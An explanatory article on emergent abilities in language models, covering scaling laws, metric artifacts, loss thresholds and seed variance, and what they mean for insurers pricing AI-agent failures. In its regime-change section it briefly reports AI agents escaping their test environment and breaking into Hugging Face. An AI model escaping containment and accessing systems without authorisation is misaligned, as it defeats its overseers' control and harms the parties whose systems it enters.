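# Emergent AI capabilities and jumps in the severity of AI failures

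## The question: from new abilities to larger losses

Emergent abilities are abilities that larger AI models have and smaller ones lack, and that can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Researchers have reported them in language models since 2022, but disagree about whether the abilities really appear suddenly or only seem to because of how tests are scored. The disagreement matters outside machine learning because a model that can do something new can also fail in a new way. If abilities arrive suddenly, losses from AI failures might grow suddenly too, and records of past losses would then be a poor guide to future ones.

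Insurers face this problem when they set premiums. Suppose an insurer covers companies for the mistakes of their AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks such as placing orders, moving money or changing software, with little human supervision. The insurer has claims from two generations of models (a generation is the set of models in use between one major release and the next). A third generation has just come out and customers are switching to it, so the insurer has to set next year's premium without any claims from the models it is about to cover.

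The case is invented, but insurers have started to cover AI failures. From January 2027, the US insurer Cowbell will sell a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy is meant to cover losses including misdirected transactions, runaway usage charges and exposed data. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, and that insurers often price AI policies using simulated tests of how likely errors are.

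### Scale, training loss and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it on huge amounts of text, adjusting the parameters so that it predicts the next piece of text better. *Scale* means the number of parameters, the amount of text, and the training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating point operations). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

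*Training loss* measures how badly the model predicts. It is usually cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p over all the steps, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that really came next. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of 0.5 has a training loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 0.9 has a training loss of 0.11. Training loss is unrelated to financial losses, such as an insurer's.

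Training loss falls smoothly with scale, following curves known as scaling laws. Bengio and colleagues report that this pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but warn that it is empirical and may break down at untested scales.

Users care about what a model can do, which researchers measure with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores do not always improve as smoothly as the training loss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a plot of score against scale, the curve for such an ability stays flat near the level of random guessing, then climbs well above it.

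One of their examples is a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then the score rose sharply at about 2·10^22 FLOP (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23 FLOP (68 billion parameters). The threshold was about five times higher for LaMDA, so it depends on the model as well as the task. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower such thresholds.

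Most academic work still uses this definition, according to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They observe that it adds unpredictability and the size of the rise to the older idea of emergence in physics. Those two need not go together, which matters a good deal for the insurer.

### How often and how much

*Failure frequency* is how often failures occur per unit of use, and *failure severity* is the size of the loss when one occurs. Pricing models treat the two separately. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to price insurance for AI agents, defines the loss on a task as L = severity × 1[failed], where 1[failed] is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it does not. If the chance of failure is p, the expected loss on a task with a given severity is p times that severity. The insurer then multiplies this by the number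 of tasks.

The insurer's two generations of claims might look like this, with two possibilities for the third:

| Model generation | Failures per million tasks | Average loss per failure | Expected loss per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Second | 40 | $3,000 | $120,000 |
| Third, if the trend holds | 20 | $4,500 | $90,000 |
| Third, if 1 failure in 100 is of a new kind that costs $5 million | 20 | $54,455 | $1,089,100 |

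Third-generation agents fail half as often as second-generation agents, whichever of the last two rows is true. But in the last row, their expected loss is about nine times that of the second generation. The new kind of failure occurs once in five million tasks on average, so an insurer who watches the first million tasks has about an 82% chance of seeing none and concluding that the trend holds.

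There is some evidence that AI failures are becoming less frequent relative to use but more severe. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for AI insurance by insurers and AI researchers, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use from 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Over a slightly longer period, the largest cases seem to have grown more serious, from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022, to a 2025 lawsuit against Google over false AI search results and tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts, to wrongful-death suits.

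Both halves of this are weak. Trout and colleagues say their data are too noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions. The largest cases could have grown just because there were more incidents. If incidents quadruple in two years, the worst of them will tend to be worse even if the distribution of severity has not changed.

### Three things called a discontinuity

When somebody says that an ability or a loss "jumped", they may mean any of three things.

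The strict meaning is a *jump at a point*, or a discontinuity in the mathematical sense. The curve has one value just below some scale and a different value just above it, with no intermediate values to find, however finely we measure.

A *steep rise* is continuous, but most of it happens between two releases. Suppose the success rate s on some task follows the smooth curve s = 1/(1 + e^(−6(x − 23.5))), where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. A developer releases four models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, and tests each on 1,000 questions.

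| Training compute (FLOP) | Released? | True success rate | Expected correct answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | yes | 0.00003% | 0 |
| 10^22 | yes | 0.012% | 0 |
| 10^23 | yes | 4.7% | 47 |
| 10^23.25 | no | 18% | 182 |
| 10^23.5 | no | 50% | 500 |
| 10^23.75 | no | 82% | 818 |
| 10^24 | yes | 95% | 953 |

The released models score 0, 0, 47 and 953 out of 1,000. These scores fit a gradual rise, but they would also fit a curve that stayed at 4.7% from 10^23 to 10^23.5 FLOP and then jumped to 95%. Telling the two apart requires testing unreleased models trained with intermediate amounts of compute, which the developer may never have trained.

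The difference still matters in practice, because testing a model of intermediate size can warn a developer of a steep rise but not of a true jump.

The remaining meaning is a change that *earlier data could not have predicted*, which depends on the forecaster as much as on the curve. In the invented example, the log-odds of success, ln(s/(1 − s)), run −15, −9, −3 and 3 over the four releases, which is a straight line. A forecaster who knew the first three values and tried the right transformation would have predicted the fourth exactly. But the smallest model succeeds about once in 3.3 million attempts and the next one about once in 8,100, so on a test of 1,000 questions the first will almost certainly score zero and the second very probably will too. That leaves one usable point, which is not enough to determine a line. Whether the same smooth curve is predictable therefore depends on how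 finely success is measured. A genuine jump can also be predictable, for example to an engineer who knows the load at which a cable snaps.

An example from Wei and colleagues shows how easily the meanings are confused. Word in Context is a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it when given one worked example in the prompt, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design, later beat chance when trained with about 2.5·10^24 FLOP. Experts had not predicted that scale alone would be enough, so the change was unforeseen. It is unknown whether it was also a jump, because the PaLM models on either side of the rise differ tenfold in compute.

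Bengio and colleagues define emergent capabilities as ones that are hard to predict "even with full information about the training setup". They add that researchers disagree about how unpredictable leaps in capability are.

### The regime-change objection

Insurers worry most about the *loss tail*, the part of the loss distribution above a high threshold, where the rare large losses lie. A regime change is a change in the process that generates losses, after which earlier losses no longer describe later ones. The objection to estimating the tail of one model generation from the claims of earlier ones runs like this:

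1. A tail estimate from past claims assumes that future losses will come from the same process as past ones.
2. A new model generation may have abilities that earlier generations lacked.
3. New abilities may cause kinds of failure that the earlier claims do not contain, with a severity of their own.
4. Such failures can matter most among the largest losses, where past claims are fewest.
5. So the estimate may fail where it matters most.

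Few people would dispute premise 1, though it is a little too strict. Actuaries routinely handle slow drift, for example by adjusting old claims for inflation. Trout and colleagues describe the requirement as "stable or gradually evolving loss distributions" and argue that AI agents change too fast to meet it. They cite a doubling every four months in the length of the coding tasks that agents can complete unaided, and note that claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. At that rate, task length grows eightfold in a year. Longer tasks do not necessarily mean larger losses, but insurers would be using claims data from agents clearly different from the ones they are pricing.

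Premise 2 doesn't require emergent abilities to be real in the strict sense. A steep rise in ability between two releases is enough to leave the insurer unprepared, since it has no claims from the models in between. Showing that some jump is a metric artifact, a product of the scoring rule, weakens the premise but doesn't refute it.

Premise 3 is the easiest to dispute. In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, uses the attack to illustrate loss scenarios "that would not otherwise have existed". But it also points out that a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whoever or whatever the intruder is, so this new cause still leads to a familiar type of claim. Trout and colleagues rely on this similarity when they suggest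 estimating severity from comparable incidents without AI, because a data breach or bad financial advice costs about as much when a human employee is responsible.

That reply seems right for a large share of ordinary claims. It works less well where AI changes how many people a single fault can hurt. Trout and colleagues cite a figure that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one of those models could affect thousands of policyholders at once. No employee's mistake does that, so the insurer's older claims are a less useful guide.

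Premise 4 is mostly arithmetic. In the last row of the claims table, the new kind of failure makes up 1% of failures but 92% of the expected loss.

Old claims could either understate or overstate the tail. They would overstate it if a new generation came with safeguards that ruled out some expensive kind of failure. To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how likely a new kind of failure is and how much it would cost, and it can't work out either from "may fail."

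### The links between a training run and a loss estimate

Four links connect a larger model to an estimate of extreme losses. A jump can appear or disappear at any of them, and the chance of predicting it varies by link.

- *From training loss to test score.* The training loss falls smoothly and some scores rise abruptly. Either the scoring rule creates the abruptness or the model has really changed in what it can do.
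- *From test score to completed harmful action.* An agent that empties a company's bank account has to log in, find the payment system, get past an approval step and send the money. A benchmark score on any one of those steps is not the probability of getting through all of them.
- *From action to size of loss.* The same unauthorised transfer may cost $500 or $5 million, depending on what is in the account and how soon somebody notices. A transfer limit can keep the loss small however able the agent becomes.
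- *From recorded losses to a fitted tail.* Statisticians fit a curve to the few largest losses on record and extend it to sizes that nobody has yet seen. The insurer in the example would have to do this with two generations of claims, which may not contain a single failure of the kind that turns out to be the most expensive in the third.

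## How smooth improvement can produce a sudden jump in scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden rises in benchmark scores are artifacts of the metric. On their account, models make steadily fewer errors as they get larger, but under some scoring rules the score barely rises at first and then climbs steeply.

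### From one token to a whole answer

Language models produce text one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word, or a digit or two). Schaeffer and colleagues start from the loss on a single token and suppose that it falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative.

The power law is only for illustration, and another smooth decline would do as well. Since the loss on a token is −ln p, the formula also gives p, the probability of the correct token:

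p(N) = e^(−(N/c)^α)

Now take a task whose answer is L tokens long, such as a sum with L digits. Under the *exact match* rule, the model gets one point if every token is right and nothing otherwise. If errors on different tokens are independent of each other, then

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L

A gentler rule counts the errors. *Token edit distance* is the number of tokens somebody would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. Leaving aside additions and deletions, it is roughly

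edit distance(N) ≈ L × (1 − p(N))

The table works this through for c = 1 billion and α = −0.5, which are invented values.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Accuracy, L = 1 | Accuracy, L = 5 | Edit distance, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.16 | 4.2% | 0.00001% | 4.8 |
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 73% | 21% | 1.4 |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |
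| 1 trillion | 0.03 | 97% | 85% | 0.2 |

Going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters removes 1.6 errors from the average five-token answer but raises accuracy by less than one percentage point. The next tenfold increase removes 1.8 errors and raises accuracy by 20 points. The early progress barely affects accuracy because exact match scores an answer with three errors the same as one with five.

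The L = 5 column shows a steep rise, not a jump at a point, but a small test can again make it look like a jump. With 100 questions, a researcher could easily record 0, 0 and 21 correct answers for the first three models and conclude that the first two lacked the ability. Another cause, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, is that researchers often have few large models to test, so they see little of the curve where it rises.

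Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in the strict sense. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, has a metric called Multiple Choice Grade that gives one point if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from zero points to one. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. But a benchmark averages over many questions, so its score jumps only if many of them cross the halfway mark at about the same model size.

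### Three tests of the argument

The first test used four of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues had them multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, scores showed the familiar sudden rise with model size when answers had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved gradually with size.

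They then generated more test questions. On the larger tests, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match, so every model had some of the ability, even where its success rate was too low for the original tests to detect. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

This is good evidence that the smaller models could do some arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that improvement was smooth across the whole range of sizes, because the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Four points can lie close to a smooth curve even if ability jumped abruptly between the two largest models.

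The second test was a meta-analysis of published BIG-Bench results. A jump should show up under any reasonable metric if abilities really appear suddenly, but under only a few if the metric creates it. Schaeffer and colleagues searched for jumps using an existing *emergence score*, which divides the range of a model family's scores by the size of a typical step from one model to the next (the square root of the median squared step). The emergence score is negative if performance falls with size. For five models of increasing size, scores of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 give 40/10 = 4, while scores of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 40 give 40/1 = 40.

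At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence by this measure. A high emergence score only suggests a jump, so the researchers also used a list of emergent abilities annotated by hand by Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper that defined the term. These abilities appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and over 92% of the abilities appeared under just two, Multiple Choice Grade and Exact String Match.

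The 92% is less striking if those two metrics also score most of BIG-Bench, since most of the reported jumps would then appear under them anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores the same task with several metrics, and that the jumps were missing under the others. They also checked individual tasks where Google's LaMDA models jumped under Multiple Choice Grade, and found that the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

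Chance may also account for some of the reported jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper gives about a million, apparently by mistake). Anyone who looks through that many curves will find a few that seem to jump.

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps. They chose image models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden abilities there. They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then invented a metric that counts the images whose error is below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs the score rose abruptly. They did much the same with transformers (the type of network behind language models) that classify handwritten characters.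 Accuracy on single characters rose steadily, but a score that required several characters in a row to be right appeared to jump.

The vision experiments show that a scoring rule alone can create a jump, but they don't show how many of the jumps reported in language models arose that way.

### How far the argument reaches

Schaeffer and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They write that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and they caution that the paper does not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities. Their argument explains how a score can jump while the underlying error rate changes smoothly, but whether the error rate is smooth has to be checked for each task. Training loss is an average over enormous amounts of text, so it could fall smoothly while the loss on one narrow kind of answer drops suddenly. Metric choice accounts for some but not all reported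 cases, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally.

The independence assumption is false, as the paper notes in a footnote. Suppose a model either knows how to carry digits or doesn't, so that its five tokens are either all right or all wrong. Accuracy on the whole answer then equals p instead of p^5. The 10-billion-parameter model in the table would score 73% instead of 21%, and scoring by exact match would not make the curve any steeper. The more errors cluster in this way, the less of a jump the scoring rule can explain. The geometric decline in GPT-3's arithmetic accuracy with length suggests that its errors clustered only mildly, but other tasks may differ.

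The argument also doesn't establish which metric people should care about. If an agent pays a $1,000 invoice as $9,000, the token edit distance is probably one, but the customer has lost $8,000. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that they know of no studies measuring whether people's judgement works by thresholds. Some harms are all-or-nothing, and exact match may be the better measure for those.

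The argument appeals to forecasters because a jump that is an artifact of the metric should be predictable. The five-token accuracies of the two smallest models in the table, 0.00001% and 0.7%, give little idea of what comes next. But their losses, 3.16 and 1.00, determine both constants in the power law. The formula then predicts a loss of 0.32 for the 10-billion-parameter model, and so an accuracy of 21%, before anyone has trained it. Scores on real benchmarks have been harder to predict.

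### Why multiple-choice scores stay hard to predict

A year later, all three researchers were part of a larger group that published *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). The group studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the model's score tracked training compute, and they repeated this at every stage of the calculation that turns a model's raw probabilities into a grade.

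Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written. The scorer then keeps only the listed options, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the initial log-probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After rescaling, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and marking answers right or wrong reduced the correlations further.

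A model can assign more probability to the correct answer of a multiple-choice question and still start getting it wrong, because the probability of a wrong option can rise more. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.04, which clearly lowers its loss. If it also raises the probability of one wrong answer from 0.005 to 0.05, the question goes from right to wrong. These numbers are invented, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options typically rise together with compute. For a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

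To predict the grade, a forecaster has to predict what happens to each wrong option on each question. Averaging over questions doesn't remove this difficulty, because the grade on each question depends on whether one specific wrong answer overtakes the right one.

This qualifies the 2023 paper's suggestion that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting. The Brier score is continuous, but switching to it did not restore the lost correlation, because it also depends on the wrong options. A metric can therefore remove an apparent jump and still be hard to extrapolate.

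### Forecasting task scores since 2025

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to use, or improved suddenly.

Small experimental choices could also change the results. On CoQA, a benchmark of questions asked in conversation, one set of training data looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, and worse when they measured it on computer code. Scores on Commonsense QA followed a clean trend in one group's experiments and an irregular one in another's, although the two groups used some of the same training data.

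Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained their own models at Apple, with up to 17 billion parameters, and skipped the loss altogether. Their law connects accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

−ln Q = A / C^α

A and α are positive constants fitted to each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, Q is first adjusted so that random guessing scores zero. The exact-match model above has the same form, since −ln(accuracy) = L × (N/c)^α, with model size in place of compute. Krajewski and colleagues don't claim to know why their law works.

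They fitted the direct law to models trained with up to 6·10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2 percentage points over twelve benchmarks and was largest, at 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In a separate comparison, the direct law was off by 1.5 points, while methods that first predict a loss and then convert it into accuracy were off by 4.4 to 4.7 points, because errors in the first step carried over into the second.

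The two results can be reconciled because Krajewski and colleagues' method predicts how an ability will grow once it is visible, and a new ability is by definition one that smaller models don't visibly have. The researchers fitted their law only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, and they kept the architecture and the mix of training data fixed. Their fits were unreliable below a threshold that differs from task to task. Models trained on web text alone stayed at chance on maths and code.

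A new model generation also tends to change more than the amount of compute. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models trained with equal compute on different data score differently on the same tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds that further training after the main run, such as training a model to follow instructions, can shift scores substantially without changing the pretraining compute.

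One way to measure progress below the threshold is to let the model try each problem many times. *Pass-at-k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) used up to 10,000 attempts per problem to forecast the maths results of a 12-billion-parameter model from smaller and less trained ones. Forecasts based on compute became reliable only when they included models within roughly a factor of 100 of the target's compute.

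They also tried predicting pass rates from the probability that a model gives to a correct written solution. The formula's constants stabilized using models trained with up to about 100,000 times less compute than the target, but its forecasts were only about as accurate as the others. To apply it to a model that hasn't been trained yet, a forecaster would first have to predict the probability it will give to the solutions.

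Written solutions are also useful because a model that can't solve a problem may still follow someone else's solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ran models over expert solutions and recorded, for instance, how often the expert's next token was among the model's top five guesses. They used such measures from early in one 7-billion-parameter model's training to predict its scores on ten benchmarks after about 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from general loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. These forecasts covered only one model, so they don't show that measures from a small model can predict a larger model's scores. The benchmarks were also multiple-choice tests, not tasks for agents.

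van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, come closest to forecasting an ability that small models appear to lack. They make the test easier by giving the model hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and more help has much the same effect as a larger model. In Delphi, a family of models that researchers trained at a series of sizes, every model below 10^22 FLOP scores close to zero on GSM8K. With half the words of the solution visible, models trained with a thousandth of that compute already score above 7%.

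The researchers fitted a single S-shaped curve to small models' accuracy as a function of both compute and help, then used it to predict the accuracy of a large model with no help. In the best case, where a stronger model guided the weaker ones, a curve fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP predicted the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 points of its actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models without help gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder benchmarks, the method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

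That is a large improvement, but the Delphi forecasts needed several training runs for most model sizes. With only the original runs, the average error was 10.2 points instead of 3.3. Delphi was also the only one of the five families in which every model followed the same training recipe. The main results from van Adrichem and colleagues exclude cases in which no model in the family scored above zero, so they don't measure how often the method would predict a rise that doesn't happen.

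Long tasks for agents are harder still, because repeated attempts quickly become unaffordable. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a single attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyber-attack exercise costs $3,000 to $5,000. If an agent succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, observing one success would cost $30 million to $50 million on average. A hint could be the opening part of a successful attempt, which the agent then has to finish. The researchers propose this but have not tried it, and it requires a record of a successful attempt.

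## Evidence that some jumps remain under continuous metrics

Some jumps remain even under scoring rules that give credit for partial progress. Berti and colleagues point out that the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues already contained examples, such as questions about the periodic table and translation from French to English. Those results came from a few models of widely spaced sizes. Two later groups trained their own models to look more closely.

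### A threshold in training loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots test scores against training loss instead of model size. Size is a poor measure of how much a model has learned, because a small model trained on a lot of text can beat a larger one trained on less. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a snapshot of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the snapshots on twelve benchmarks.

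On eight benchmarks, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start of training. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. (At a loss of 2.2, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next tokens is about 0.11.) The four were MMLU, which has four-option exam questions in subjects such as law and history; C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese; GSM8K; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same.

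This is stronger evidence than the early curves for two reasons. Du and colleagues had dozens of closely spaced snapshots, so a wide gap between models can't explain the flat stretch and the bend. MMLU also has 14,042 test questions, so a guessing model's score would typically differ from 25% by only about 0.4 percentage points. Even a weak ability is therefore unlikely to go unnoticed.

However, scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2, so the curve bends at that threshold but has no break. A forecaster who has seen only the flat part could still fail to predict the climb.

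### Two continuous metrics, and what guessing scores on them

Accuracy on MMLU is all or nothing for each question, so Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. *Correct-choice probability* is the probability that the model gives to the right option, averaged over the questions. The *Brier score* looks at all the options. For each one, take the gap between the model's probability p and the truth y, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Square the gaps, add them up, and average over the N questions:

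Brier score = (1/N) × Σ over questions Σ over options (y − p)²

Lower is better. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. (For two-option questions, the version used earlier is half this sum.)

The next table compares four imaginary models on a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often. The first and third models are examples from Du and colleagues.

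| Model | Accuracy | Correct-choice probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain of A | 25% | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Always gives A 0.7 and the rest 0.1 each | 25% | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| Always gives each option 0.25 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Certain and right on one question in five, 0.25 for each option on the rest | 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The first three models' answers do not depend on the questions, yet the Brier score halves between the first and the third, only because the bias towards one answer letter disappears. On MMLU and C-Eval, the real models' Brier scores also fell before the loss threshold, but they did not drop below 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability, until after it. The probability of the correct choice stayed flat and then rose, as accuracy did.

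A continuous metric can improve smoothly while the ability it is supposed to measure is absent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jumps on some BIG-Bench tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues calculate that, on those tasks, only the largest model scored better than it would have by giving every answer equal probability. Their calculation assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the score in a particular way, which Du and colleagues inferred from the published values. If they are right, most of the smooth improvement took place among models that could not yet do the tasks.

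Their own result is also incomplete, because they applied the continuous metrics only to the two exam benchmarks. They measured the GSM8K threshold with exact match, and the hint experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that models scoring near zero on GSM8K already have some of the ability.

It's also unclear whether the models acquired the knowledge at the threshold on the exams or learned to answer with a letter. Du and colleagues note that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start, so the format can't be the whole explanation. They suspect that MMLU and C-Eval are harder than RACE.

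The researchers also could not check the threshold on other developers' models. Scores also followed loss in two public families, Pythia and LLaMA. But the largest Pythia model still performed at chance level on MMLU and GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers had not published the snapshots needed to look for a threshold.

### Emergence defined by loss

Du and colleagues proposed a new definition. An ability is emergent if models with a higher training loss lack it and models with a lower training loss have it. If guessing counts as zero, the score on such an ability is

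score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the training loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as the loss falls. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model was, and N₀ and α are constants. Setting L equal to η gives the model size at which the ability appears:

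N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

With the threshold η = 2.2 and invented values of L∞ = 1.8, N₀ = 100 million and α = 0.3, the ability appears at about 2.1 billion parameters. If the developer uses more text and L∞ falls to 1.7, the ability appears at about 1 billion. This explains why the model size at which an ability appears differs so much between model families and drops over time, which the older definition leaves unexplained.

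The formula has limited use for predicting new abilities. Scaling laws can forecast when a model will reach a given loss, but nobody knows the threshold η for an ability until some model has passed it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 2.2 is specific to one mix of training text and one tokenizer, so other developers can't apply it directly to their own models. Loss also does not always determine ability. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do.

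A possible reason for thresholds comes from another experiment in the same survey. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mix, the models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. There was also a critical model size, and both transitions showed up in the loss on held-out text, which is a continuous measure. The proposed explanation is that different material competes for a model's limited capacity, and rare material gets none until it makes up enough of the mix or the model is large enough.

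That experiment is one of the clearest counterexamples to the idea that a smooth average loss implies smooth progress on everything, although it used invented facts and was designed to make the effect visible.

### Training the same model hundreds of times

Du and colleagues trained each of their models once, as nearly all researchers do. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the same model is trained more than once. Training involves random choices, mainly the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples. A number called the *seed* fixes these choices. Runs with different seeds produce different models, even with the same size, data and settings.

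The researchers chose tasks that very small models can learn in a few hours. In the counting task, a model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and writes out all the numbers from the first to the second. In the addition task, it adds two long numbers and writes the answer backwards, with markers that help it line up the digits. The training examples were up to 30 items long for counting and 35 digits long for addition, and the test examples were 60 items and 40 digits long. Only a model that has learned a general procedure, rather than a shortcut for the lengths it practised on, can solve the longer problems.

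The researchers trained 250 models to count and 200 to add at each model size. They made the models larger either by adding layers or by widening each layer, and measured width by the number of attention heads (units that let the model use information from earlier tokens).

At many sizes the runs split into two clusters, one that could handle the longer problems and one that mostly could not. Whether a plot of accuracy against size showed a jump therefore depended on chance. On the counting task, seed 93 gave a sudden rise and seed 205 a nearly straight line. Zhao and colleagues picked these two as the extremes among 250 seeds. They also note that runs with the same seed at different model sizes have no meaningful connection, so each curve is a series of independent draws.

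Suppose, for example, that failed runs score 2% and successful runs score 90% at every model size, and only the chance of success changes with size.

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average over many runs | One developer's single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| 2 | 30% | 28% | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 46% | 2% |
| 4 | 70% | 64% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The average score rises steadily, but this developer sees the ability appear suddenly at size 4, and another might see it appear at size 2. About 57% of developers who train one model per size would see a single clean jump, and most of the others would see the score go up and down.

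In the addition results, the most common score jumped at a certain size, as a benchmark score does for an emergent ability. But the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose gradually.

In one exception, no two-layer run succeeded on the longer additions, but a cluster of highly successful runs appeared with three layers. The same happened when the width increased from one attention head to two. Zhao and colleagues interpret these thresholds as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs still failed at sizes somewhat above the minimum, so a single performance curve can jump at a size well above the one at which the ability first becomes possible. The appearance of the successful cluster is the closest of these findings to a jump at a single point. Depths between two and three layers can't be tested because layers come in whole numbers.

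On the counting task, making the models wider first reduced average accuracy and then raised it. Successful runs kept getting better as width increased, but over part of the range fewer runs succeeded.

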